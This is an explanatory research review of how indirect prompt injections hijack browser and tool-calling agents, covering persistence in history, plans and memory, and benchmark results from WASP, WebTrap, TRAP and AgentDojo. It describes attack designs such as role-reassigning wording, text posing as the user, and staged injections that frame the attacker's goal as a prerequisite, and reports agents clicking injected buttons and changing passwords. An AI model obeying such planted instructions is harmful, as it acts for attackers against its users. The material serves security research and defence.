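# How injected instructions and hijacked goals persist or lapse in browser-based AI agents

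## How text from a web page stays with a browser agent

A browser agent is a language model that observes web pages and clicks, types, scrolls and navigates for a user. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use were early commercial examples. The user states a goal once, such as buying a kettle or comparing flights, and the agent works through as many pages as the goal requires. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, in product reviews, forum posts and comments on software projects.

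Indirect prompt injection is security researchers' term for an instruction that a third party places in content the agent reads while doing the user's task. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in one input, so it can mistake a sentence in a review for part of its task. The injected goal is the outcome the instruction is meant to produce, and a hijack is a period in which the agent pursues that goal.

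Many injected goals take several steps across several pages, so the instruction must keep influencing the agent's actions after the agent leaves the page that contained it. Persistence here means this continued influence. It depends first on what the software around the model copies from one step to the next.

### The agent cycle

An agent runs in a cycle. Software captures the current page and passes it to the model as a structured list of page elements, a screenshot, or both. The model writes reasoning and names an action, such as clicking a certain button. The software carries out the action in the browser, the page changes, and the cycle starts again.

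The model keeps no information between calls. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) attributes agents' heavy reliance on external memory to this lack of state. At step 7, the model has information about steps 1 to 6 only if the software includes it in the input again.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, write the model's input at step t as

xₜ = (gᵤ, hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

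Here gᵤ is the user's goal and oₜ is the current observation, meaning the page as the agent sees it now. The middle term, hₜ₋₁, is the interaction history: the past observations, actions and thoughts that the software supplies at each new step. Given this input, the model assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent takes an action aₜ drawn from them. If rₜ stands for the reasoning written at step t, the simplest way to update the history is to append everything that has just happened:

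hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (oₜ, rₜ, aₜ)

The next input is then xₜ₊₁ = (gᵤ, hₜ, oₜ₊₁). The page from step t is now part of the history hₜ, and under this rule it stays there for the rest of the run. A sentence the agent reads at step 2 is in the input again at steps 3, 4 and 5, even if it is unrelated to the task. The user's goal remains one short text while the history grows.

Page text can also persist through the agent's reasoning, rₜ. An agent that reasons about a sentence will often restate it, and the restatement enters the history as the agent's own writing. The thought log, the part of the history that records this reasoning, can therefore preserve a page's content after the software has deleted the page.

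### Five places where page text can survive

The current page is the most obvious place for an injected instruction to remain, and it is replaced when the agent navigates elsewhere. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta for prompt injection against web agents, tested one design in which the instruction has almost nowhere else to remain. That design uses the standard software of VisualWebArena, a research environment of self-hosted websites, and shows the model only the current view of the page, the current web address and the user's objective. An instruction to do something on a different page must still be in the model's context when the agent arrives there, but by then the original page is no longer shown. Only the web address can carry text over, because the agent got it from the previous page.

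The interaction history survives navigation, but designers usually limit its length because a model can take in only so much text at once, an amount called its context window. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024) observe in *Agent-E* that the raw code of a single web page often exceeds that window, and that even simplified pages may overfill it after a few interactions. Of the other two designs that Evtimov and colleagues tested, one keeps at most three past observations. The other, Anthropic's reference implementation of Computer Use, supplies the last ten screenshots and all of the model's own previous text. Under that second rule, any remark about a planted sentence in the agent's reasoning stays in the history even after ten newer screenshots have displaced the one that showed the sentence.

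UK AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page for Inspect, a toolkit researchers use to test many kinds of agents, lists three other ways to shorten the history: a model summarizes it, the software edits out content such as tool results and reasoning, or the software trims it to a set share of its length. Editing out both tool results and reasoning would remove a planted sentence along with the agent's comments on it. The effect of a summary is harder to predict. It may omit the sentence or reword it, and if the sentence is reworded, the model may have no way to tell that a stranger wrote the original.

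Some agents also keep a plan, a list of subtasks that they write at the start and consult as they work. Patlan and colleagues treat it as a separate element of the input, alongside the user's task, the page data, fixed background knowledge and the history. Page text gets into the plan when the agent revises the plan based on something it has read. Replanning can remove the text, though an agent that edits its old plan instead of writing a new one may keep the added step. Text in the plan also has a different role from text in the history, because the plan lists what to do next rather than what has happened.

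Memory notes are a summary of facts, progress and next steps that the agent writes for itself during one task. They contain only what the agent chooses to record, so less text from a web page gets into them than into a verbatim history. Once truncation has removed the early steps, the agent relies on these notes more than on any other record. Text stays in the notes when the agent navigates to another page, and is removed when the agent rewrites them without it.

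When a session ends, the agent normally loses the current page, the history, the plan and the notes. What remains is long-term memory, the records that the software keeps after a task ends and retrieves in later tasks. Text stays there until somebody deletes it, but it affects the agent only when the software retrieves it. Patlan and colleagues cite an earlier memory attack on ElizaOS, a financial agent rather than a browser agent, in which text planted in a stored history reached later conversations with other users.

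### Browser-use and Agent-E

Two open-source agents combine these carriers differently. Browser-use, first released in November 2024, has a single controller. At each step, one model picks the next action based on the user's goal, the current page and the record of its past actions. No separate component checks that choice against a plan.

Browser Use's *All Parameters*, the developer's reference page for the 0.x versions, describes a setting that limits how many past steps the model sees. The setting is empty by default, which means the agent keeps every step. In those versions, the entry for a past step holds the agent's verdict on its last action, a short memory of progress, the next goal and the results of its actions, but not a copy of the page. Page text therefore lasts if an action returned it as a result or if the agent wrote it down. A fast mode drops the verdict, the next goal and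 the thinking, leaving only the memory field to track the agent's progress.

Agent-E, which Emergence AI published in July 2024, divides the work between two model-driven components. A planner breaks the user's task into subtasks and gives them one at a time to a browser navigation agent (the navigator), which carries out each one on the page and reports back. Abuelsaad and colleagues ran both components on GPT-4 Turbo in their tests.

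The division between planner and navigator matters for persistence because the planner opens a new chat, with none of the previous steps in it, for every subtask. The navigator can retrieve the page in three forms: its plain text, its input fields and buttons, or a full list of its elements. After a click or keystroke, it also receives a short description of what changed, such as a new pop-up and its contents. All of this page text accumulates in the chat until the subtask ends. The navigator then returns a summary of its actions, or an answer if the planner asked a question.

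The planner therefore never sees a raw page. Abuelsaad and colleagues designed it this way to keep out noisy web code, not for security, but it means that a planted sentence can reach the planner only if the navigator includes it in the summary. After each summary, the planner checks progress against the plan and revises the plan if necessary, and at that point a sentence from the summary can become a subtask. Patlan and colleagues attacked both agents by corrupting their stored context and found Agent-E more robust, though not immune.

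The split between planning and clicking is still in use. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) describes an agent with a component that routes the task, a planner that evaluates progress every few steps, and a worker that issues individual actions.

Browser-use, by contrast, has changed considerably since researchers studied it. Patlan and colleagues published their study in June 2025, and Browser Use says in its documentation that it significantly improved memory management from version 0.3.2, released on 22 June 2025. Version 1.0, released in November 2026, works differently. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, reduces the agent to a model, a Python session and a direct connection to the browser. Browser Use explains that in each step the model writes one piece of Python code, runs it in a session that stays open and reads the output. The default step budget is 100 of these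 model requests per run, with the last reserved for returning a result.

Page text can also stay in an open Python session. A variable that holds a paragraph from a shop's website lasts as long as the session, but the model sees it again only if later code prints it. Version 1.0 also adds a way that page text could reach later tasks. After a run, the same model gets one more request, to judge how the run went, flag any suspected prompt injection, and write a few short lessons about the sites for the next agent. If a developer feeds those lessons into later runs, they become long-term memory. Measurements on the 2025 versions may not apply to this design.

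### One sentence in a five-step shopping task

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for less than 40 euros. At step 2 the agent opens a product page where a review includes the sentence "Our cat is called Biscuit." The sentence is harmless and contains no instruction, so its only purpose here is to show what happens to text from the page. At step 3 the agent is on a different page, and it does not return to the product page.

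The table shows what happens to the tracer under three simplified designs. The full-history design appends every observation, thought and action to the model's context. The last-page design gives the model only the user's goal and the current page. The notes design adds a set of notes that the agent rewrites at the end of each step.

| Step | Page in view | Full history | Last page only | Self-written notes |
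|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search results | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2 | Product page with the review | On the current page | On the current page | On the current page |
| 3 | Delivery information | In the history | Gone | In the notes, if the agent copied it at step 2 |
| 4 | Basket | In the history | Gone | In the notes, if it also survived the rewrite at step 3 |
| 5 | Checkout | In the history | Gone | In the notes, if it also survived the rewrite at step 4 |

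The sentence will still be in the input at checkout if the agent keeps its full history, but not if it keeps only the last page. If the agent keeps notes, the sentence has to be written into each new version. If the agent had an even chance of writing it down each time, the sentence would reach the input of step 5 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or in one run in eight. Real agents are unlikely to choose at random each time, and they favour text that resembles part of the task. A remark about a cat will probably never get into the notes, whereas a sentence that looks relevant to the purchase may get in at once and then be copied unchanged from one version to the next.

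Truncation limits how long text in the full-history column stays in the agent's input. With a cap of three past observations, the input at step 5 still contains the pages from steps 2, 3 and 4. The page from step 2, which contains the review, drops out at step 6. The cap counts steps, not pages, so an agent that needs many small actions to fill in one form uses up its window after fewer pages.

Neither of the two real agents fits a single column. Browser-use 0.x keeps all its steps, but mostly in its own words, so it falls between full history and notes. Agent-E's place depends on how the planner divides the task into subtasks. If all five steps belong to one subtask, the navigator's chat matches the full-history column. If a new subtask begins at step 3, the sentence is no longer in the navigator's input and persists only if the summary mentioned it.

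The table shows only that text is present, and persistence requires more. An agent may have the sentence about the cat in its input for a hundred steps without acting on it. Text can influence later actions only if it remains present in some form, even as a paraphrase or a line in a plan.

### Ways a hijack can end, and how researchers count them

A hijack lapses when it ends before the agent has completed the injected goal. The agent may return to the user's task, get lost on an unfamiliar page or run out of steps. In a detour, the agent completes the injected goal and then resumes the user's task.

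Liu and colleagues formally define the detour. Their test sites have a user area, where the legitimate task takes place, and a restricted area, which the agent must enter to complete the injected goal. A run counts as a detour if the agent starts in the user area, enters the restricted area and completes the injected goal, then returns to the user area, and the user's task is also complete by the end. The boundary between the areas makes the departure and return easy to detect. Ordinary websites have no such boundary, so an observer has to infer from the agent's actions whose goal it is pursuing.

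Evtimov and colleagues report three measures. Intermediate success is the share of runs in which the agent begins to follow an injected instruction; GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it has strayed from the user's goal. End-to-end success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the whole injected goal, which a fixed rule checks against the website's final state. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that the agent still completes when an injection is present, which a rule also checks. Without the utility score, an agent that refused to do anything would look perfectly secure.

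In the 2025 tests, one agent ran on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model since superseded, and received web pages as the results of browser tools. Over 84 runs, it strayed toward the injected goal in 72 (85.7 percent, the intermediate success rate), completed that goal in 14 (16.7 percent, end-to-end success) and completed the user's task in 59 (70.2 percent, utility under attack). Since 72 and 59 add up to 47 more than 84, the agent must have both strayed and completed the user's task in at least 47 runs. It completed the injected goal in at most 14 of those, so in at least 33 runs, about two in five of the total, a hijack began and lapsed and the agent still completed the user's task. This bound depends on how accurately the GPT-4o judge identified the runs in which the agent strayed. The rates also don't show at which step each hijack lapsed or whether the instruction was still in the model's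 input at the time.

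## When an agent accepts an injected instruction

A hijack begins only if the agent reaches the injected text, reads it as an instruction meant for the agent, and produces an action that serves the injected goal. An agent that reads the attacker's page and carries on with the user's task has resisted the instruction. The usual attack success rate, the share of all runs in which the injection works, counts this as a failed attack, but it also counts runs in which the agent finished its task without ever opening the page.

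### Reaching the injected text

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, studied tool-calling agents, which act by calling software functions, such as a calendar lookup or a file reader, instead of clicking on web pages. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, each with a set order of three tool calls, and added an injected instruction to the output of one tool. Injection depth is that tool's position in the order. At depth 1 the instruction is in the first result the agent reads, and at depth 3 the agent has normally read two harmless results before it. An attack succeeded if the agent passed the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address or a file path, to a tool that takes action. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ran every task once at each of five depths.

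The success rate fell from 60 percent at depth 1 to 20 percent at depth 2, 10 percent at depth 3 and zero at greater depths. GPT-4o-mini often answered the user after one or two tool calls and never opened the source that held the instruction, so the drop alone does not show that an agent becomes much harder to hijack as it works. Rashidi therefore counted the tool calls in each failed run. If a run had fewer calls than the depth, the agent had not reached the instruction.

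| Depth | Followed | Met and resisted | Never met | Success, all 20 runs | Success, runs that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) |

The overall rate is the product of two quantities:

success rate = (share of runs that meet the instruction) × (share of those that follow it)

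The overall rate at which GPT-4o-mini followed the injected instruction is the share of runs in which it saw the instruction multiplied by the share of those runs in which it followed it. This gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at depth 1 and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at depth 2. The overall rate drops by two thirds between the two depths, but the rate among runs in which the agent saw the instruction drops by only a seventh. At depth 3 the overall rate was 10 percent, and it would have been only 0.35 × 0.67, or 23 percent, if the agent had followed the instruction as readily as at depth 1. Most of the fall from 60 to 10 percent therefore comes from runs in which the agent never saw the instruction.

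The rest of the fall may reflect real resistance. Rashidi suggests that harmless results build up a context in which a late instruction looks out of place, but adds that the tasks that last long enough to reach depth 3 may differ from the others. The sample is small, and chance could easily produce a gap this large (Fisher's exact test on 12 of 18 against 2 of 7 gives a p-value of about 0.18). At depths 4 and 5 the agent could encounter the instruction only by making calls the task didn't require, which it did in five runs. The sorting is also indirect, because a count of tool calls doesn't prove the agent read a particular result.

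Rashidi recommends screening at least the first tool result, and also the second for tasks that involve files. Of the 18 successful attacks, 12 came at depth 1. But file tasks often required the agent to open a second source, and in those tasks the attack succeeded in three of four runs at depth 2, compared with two of four at depth 1. A browser agent on a long task routinely opens later pages, so the low overall success rates at greater depths would be weak evidence that it is safe.

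Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, never followed the injected instruction in 100 runs. But at depth 1, it resisted in only 11 of 20 runs; in the other 9, it answered the user directly without making a tool call. Zero hijacks in 11 runs is good evidence that Haiku was harder to hijack than GPT-4o-mini, but a 95 percent confidence interval allows a true hijack rate at depth 1 of up to about 26 percent.

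Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini four differently worded versions of each depth-1 instruction, all with the same target and requested action. The agent encountered the instruction in 90 to 95 percent of runs for every version, but the success rate ranged from 25 percent for a plain request to 75 percent for a version that assigned the agent a new role. With 20 runs per version, no difference from the original wording was statistically significant.

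### How much is settled at the moment of reading

An agent that reads an injected instruction may act on it at once or reason about it first. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far the outcome is already settled when the agent reads the injection. The study used tool-calling agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, team messaging, office work and travel booking.

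The researchers take a recorded run and find the first step at which the model's input contains the injected text. Software replays the recorded tool calls up to that step to restore the simulated accounts and files, then checks that the model's input matches the original. The agent then continues freely to the end of the task. The researchers usually run eight of these continuations, called branches, from the same state with the model's reasoning switched off, and four with it on. The branches differ only in what the model generates after reading the injection.

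If reading settles the matter, all branches from one state end the same way. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies from state s, and let ȳ be the rate of compliance over all states. Each outcome is either yes or no, so the total variance of the outcomes is ȳ(1 − ȳ). The read-time share is the part of this variance that lies between states:

V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V is the share of the variance in compliance that lies between states. It is 1 if the agent always complies from some states and never from the others. It is 0 if the agent complies at the same rate from every state, because the outcome then depends entirely on what the model generates afterwards. Suppose the agent complies 90 percent of the time from one state and 10 percent from another, and the two states are equally likely. The overall rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each state's rate is 0.4 from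 the average, so the variance between states is 0.16 and V is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. The remaining 36 percent of the variance comes from what the model generates after reading. Because V describes when the outcome is settled rather than how often the agent complies, an agent with a high V may be easy or hard to attack.

Jia and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba whose reasoning can be turned on or off. On 117 banking states, V was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.66 with it, a change of -0.24 (95 percent interval -0.46 to -0.09). For this comparison, they used the same sampling settings, which control the randomness of the model's output, in both modes. Alibaba recommends different settings for each mode, but changing the settings while leaving reasoning off changed V by only 0.01. Across all four suites, with 518 states and the recommended settings, reasoning lowered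 V from 0.91 to 0.62, a change of -0.29 (interval -0.38 to -0.22).

When the agent reasons, more of the outcome is still undecided after it has read the injection. To find out when the outcome is settled, Jia and colleagues took 127 branches from 33 banking states with mixed outcomes, cut the reasoning off partway, and let the model continue four times from each cut. The first 30 percent of the reasoning accounted for 36 percent of the variance that remained after the agent read the injection, the first half for 55 percent, and the first 70 percent for 62 percent. An early mention of the injection was of little use in predicting the outcome, because the agent discussed it early in most of the runs where it complied and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

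Reasoning doesn't reliably protect an agent. It lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance rate across the four suites from 42 to 32 percent, but it raised the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B from 6 to 51 percent on banking tasks, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62 to 80 percent on banking and messaging tasks. V also differs between models. It was only 0.25 for SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, with reasoning on or off, which means this agent behaved erratically from the start.

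The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of injection. When the injected text posed as a message from the user, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's V on banking tasks by 0.25. When the text openly told the agent to disregard its instructions, the drop was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, although the agent reasoned for about as long. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent deliberates when it seems to face two legitimate requests from the same person, and has less to weigh when the text is an obvious override. They did not test this explanation directly.

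An agent sometimes reads an injection at one step and acts on it at a later one. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the injection in the same step it read it in 29 percent of the complying banking runs and 66 percent of the complying messaging runs. In the others, it first complied at a later step, with the earlier tool output still in its interaction history. The injection's persistence can therefore matter even before the first hijacked action.

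These results come from one benchmark without a browser. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, produced the starting states for all but one model, so most of the other models continued a history they had not written. With reasoning on, two runs of Qwen3 or Nemotron from the same state agreed only 65 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model and suite. A web benchmark that runs each case once can therefore still estimate an average well, but the result for any single case may change on a rerun.

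### Acceptance on web pages

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests browser agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combines 18 user tasks with 35 injected texts, for 630 runs per model. Each text is designed to make the agent click a button or link that leads to an attacker's site, and one click counts as a successful attack. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent accepts the injected instruction, but not what it does on the attacker's site.

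| Model, all released in 2025 | User tasks completed without an injection | Runs in which the agent clicked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The margins of error for the click rates are between 2.6 and 3.9 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower click rate than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but this may not be because it resists injected instructions better. It completed only 22 percent of the user tasks when nobody attacked it, so in many of its 630 runs it may have got lost before it reached the injected text. The click rate includes those runs. A run without a click also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent met the injected text and then used up its budget of 35 steps.

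Agents were much more likely to accept an injected instruction when it seemed to belong to the task. When Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording to refer to the user's request, clicks across six models rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 in 210 on a food-delivery task. The type of page element also mattered. On one email task, three models clicked injected buttons in 46 to 66 percent of runs, but injected links in only 6 to 9 percent.

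The agents' written reasoning shows that they click injected buttons for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a new deadline in an email when it found an injected button. It reasoned that the button would reveal the rest of the message, and clicked it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked to collect negative restaurant reviews, mistook injected text for a policy notice blocking the page and clicked to accept its terms. Both models justified the click as a step towards the user's goal, and that justification goes into the thought log.

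GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked the injected button without recording any reasoning, possibly because the injected text had asked for little narration. Jia and colleagues describe a similar case in which half of Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the injected request. The agent still changed the account password as the injection asked, and did so again in all four continuations from that point, so the outcome was already settled even though the text did not show it.

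An agent can also resist openly or silently. On another review task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered text posing as a friendly shortcut. It called the reviews suspicious, told the user about them and completed what it could of the task. GPT-5, searching restaurant reviews for a discount code, scrolled past an injection four times without mentioning it and reported that there was no code. It may have recognised the attack or found the text irrelevant. Rashidi notes the same ambiguity in the runs classed as resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently to one calendar injection in two runs with the same set-up, clicking the link in one and dismissing it as a distraction in the other. Korgul and colleagues picked these traces as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

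### Developers' rates for 2026 models

Most public figures for newer models come from their developers' system cards, the test reports that accompany a release. The latest rates here date from July and August 2026, so they do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which appeared on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, or the models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

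Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the lowest rate of successful injection in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the model's system card for a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In the card, Anthropic counts robustness to injection in coding, computer use and browser use among the largest gains over the previous model, Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. The table adds older Anthropic results with clearer test conditions.

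| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given with the rate | Not given with the rate | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 | Not given with the rate | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Rate is per attempt | Not given with the rate | 3.77% |
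| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent using a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% |

The number of attempts alone can change the attack success rate severalfold, as VentureBeat's Opus 4.6 figures show, and the rate at one attempt can't predict the rate at 15 or 100. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86 percent of the time. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder to attack than others.

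Safeguards, such as filters around the model, make it hard to compare even two models from one developer. In a comparison based on the Opus 4.8 card from May 2026, VentureBeat put the hijack rate for Anthropic's browser agent at 31 percent before safeguards engaged. That card also used 129 browser environments. If the zero for Opus 5 includes safeguards, some of the improvement comes from them rather than the model. If the 129 scenarios are treated as independent trials, zero hijacks would be consistent with a true rate of about 2 percent.

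The developers also test different things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rates are averages across its own test environments. They are not specific to browsers, since indirect injections can also arrive through emails, files, code repositories and tool responses. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, according to VentureBeat. Meta's evaluation used 97 AgentDojo tasks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

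Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates also have different denominators. In the Opus 4.5 browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attacks to what has worked, 100 attempts per environment and calculated the rate over the attacks that the model encountered. This rate corresponds to the last column of the depth table, where GPT-4o-mini scored 57 percent at depth 2 instead of 20. OpenAI's rate is a share of attack attempts. If some of those attempts never reached the model, OpenAI's method would give a lower rate than Anthropic's for an equally resistant agent.

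## How far a hijack runs within one task

An agent that has begun to follow an injected instruction has often done little damage yet. It may have opened an account's settings page, but the attacker gains nothing until the agent changes a setting and saves it. The click rates from the TRAP benchmark stop at the first of these actions. The rest of the hijack needs a second number:

end-to-end success = intermediate success × completion ratio

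The completion ratio is the share of hijacks an agent begins in which it completes the whole injected goal. If an agent begins a hijack in 80 of 100 runs and completes the injected goal in 20, the ratio is 25 percent and 60 hijacks lapse. Another agent might begin a hijack in only 20 of 100 runs and complete the goal every time. Both have an end-to-end success rate of 20 percent, but the first would become far more dangerous if it completed more of the hijacks it began.

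### Many starts and few completions on realistic websites

Evtimov and colleagues built WASP to measure both stages on working websites. They hosted copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and filled them with pages from the originals. The attacker is an ordinary member who can open an issue or write a post but can't change the page layout, add pop-ups or edit other people's comments.

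The 21 injected goals are security violations, such as deleting a project, making a stranger its owner or changing the email address on an account. The user's tasks are much easier, like upvoting a post or commenting on an issue. The goals and tasks combine into 42 scenarios, each run with two forms of injection, for a total of 84 runs per agent. Each run opens on the page that contains the injection, so agents can't avoid it by finishing early, as GPT-4o-mini often did in Rashidi's tests.

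The table gives the 2025 results without any added warning in the agent's instructions. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Agent | Hijacks begun, of 84 | Completed | Completion ratio | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool calling, tool instructions in system message | 72 | 14 | 19% | 70% |
| o1, tool calling, tool instructions in developer message | 49 | 13 | 27% | 67% |
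| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, Computer Use | 49 | 5 | 10% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Computer Use | 45 | 3 | 7% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 45 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena, text and screenshots | 36 | 3 | 8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini, VisualWebArena, text | 29 | 2 | 7% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena, text | 27 | 1 | 4% | 82% |

In every row of the table, at least 73 percent of the hijacks that began later lapsed. To find out why, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 injected goals under one user task. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. In some runs, the agent then went back to the user's task. In others, it clicked on unrelated parts of the page while its reasoning still described an attempt to reach the injected goal.

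An agent that can't navigate GitLab for its user also can't navigate it for an attacker, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". Without any injection, the agents they tested completed only 2 to 21 percent of a set of ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks, with o1 completing the most.

Results from the two models in the tool-calling design support this explanation. GPT-4o-mini began 45 hijacks and completed none, while o1, in one of its two versions, began 49 and completed 13. Since the models began hijacks about equally often, nearly all of the difference in completions arose after the hijacks began.

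Competence doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4o completed 19 percent of the ordinary tasks when it read pages as text, almost as many as o1, yet it completed only 1 of its 27 hijacks. The software around o1 also gave it a short history to draw on, which GPT-4o lacked.

In one GPT-4o run, a hijack ended because the agent's input no longer included the page it had come from. The user had asked the agent to comment on an issue, and an injection on the issue's page told it to go to the account's profile page and make the profile public. The agent opened the profile page but went back to looking for the issue without changing the setting. It failed the user's task too, because the user had written only "the given issue" and the agent could no longer see the page that phrase referred to.

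An injection can put the whole instruction in the page text, or put part of it in a link's web address, where it is still available after the agent clicks. In the VisualWebArena design, GPT-4o with screenshots completed none of the 10 hijacks it began from page text and 3 of the 26 it began from links. GPT-4o-mini completed none of 12 from page text and 2 of 17 from links.

The order reversed in designs that keep some history, where agents completed a larger share of hijacks from page text than from links. The first o1 version in the table completed 10 of 31 from page text and 4 of 41 from links. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 3 of 11 from page text and 0 of 34 from links. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which saw only screenshots, may not have seen the whole address. Links also hide the injected goal until the agent clicks, so more agents take the first step, including many that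 may never have adopted a harmful goal. A low completion ratio can therefore result from an easy first step as well as from agents dropping the injected goal early.

### Longer routes and an easier injected goal

Liu and colleagues published WebTrap in May 2026 to study hijacks over longer runs. They built their own sites out of simple pages, each with a title, some text and a few buttons, because full-size websites contain so much irrelevant material that it is hard to tell whether that material or the injection caused an agent to fail.

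The user asks a question that the agent can answer only from one page at the end of a branch, such as a page about dietary requests on a travel site. The agent is not allowed to type addresses or use a search box, so it has to reach the page by clicking. Each click adds a new page to its interaction history. The target page is 6 clicks deep in the short tasks, 8 in the medium ones and 10 in the long ones. A complete run takes around 20 steps, compared with about 7 in WebArena, the benchmark that supplied the ordinary tasks for WASP.

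A single two-way link joins this user area to the restricted area, which holds versions of WASP's GitLab and Reddit goals. Liu and colleagues simplified these goals but kept them recognisably dangerous, so that an agent would not look safe merely because it lacked the skill to carry them out. Incompetence therefore protects agents much less than it did in WASP, and WebTrap's higher completion rates are partly a result of the test's design.

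The attack, also called WebTrap, uses up to three injected texts that the agent encounters in stages. The early text only steers the agent's navigation. Later text presents the injected goal as a prerequisite for the user's task and directs the agent back to that task afterwards. If the agent believes this, it doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker. The attacker knows the layout of the user area but not the user's exact question or the contents of the restricted area.

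For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran several older attacks. The most successful was the "hijacking text" from WASP, a single fixed injection written with knowledge of the user's task. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model from 2025, controlled the agent. The same model also checked at each step whether a hijack had begun. Each depth had 24 tasks with GitLab goals and 18 with Reddit goals.

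Before these tests, the researchers checked whether a single, plain injection could cause a detour. The injected instruction was either to visit one other page or to follow a side branch for several pages, and then to return. The researchers ran each version 50 times at depths of 6 and 10. Agents made both kinds of detour but completed the longer one less often.

### What share of begun hijacks reach their goal

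On the long GitLab tasks, agents that met the hijacking text began a hijack in 91.67 percent of runs and completed the injected goal in 58.33 percent. Under WebTrap the figures were 95.83 and 66.67 percent. Dividing the second number by the first gives the completion ratios:

hijacking text: 58.33 / 91.67 = 64 percent (14 of 22 hijacks)

WebTrap: 66.67 / 95.83 = 70 percent (16 of 23 hijacks)

The table extends the calculation to all three depths, with one run for each of the 24 GitLab tasks.

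| Tasks | Attack | Begun | Completed | Completion ratio | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Hijacking text | 91.67% | 58.33% | 64% | 41.67% |
| Long | WebTrap | 95.83% | 66.67% | 70% | 75.00% |
| Medium | Hijacking text | 37.50% | 25.00% | 67% | 66.67% |
| Medium | WebTrap | 87.50% | 58.33% | 67% | 41.67% |
| Short | Hijacking text | 50.00% | 29.17% | 58% | 100.00% |
| Short | WebTrap | 75.00% | 50.00% | 67% | 91.67% |

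WebTrap completed more attacks than the simpler hijacking text at every depth, but on GitLab tasks this was mainly because it started more hijacks. On the medium tasks, WebTrap started 21 hijacks and the simpler text started 9, and two thirds of each group reached their goal.

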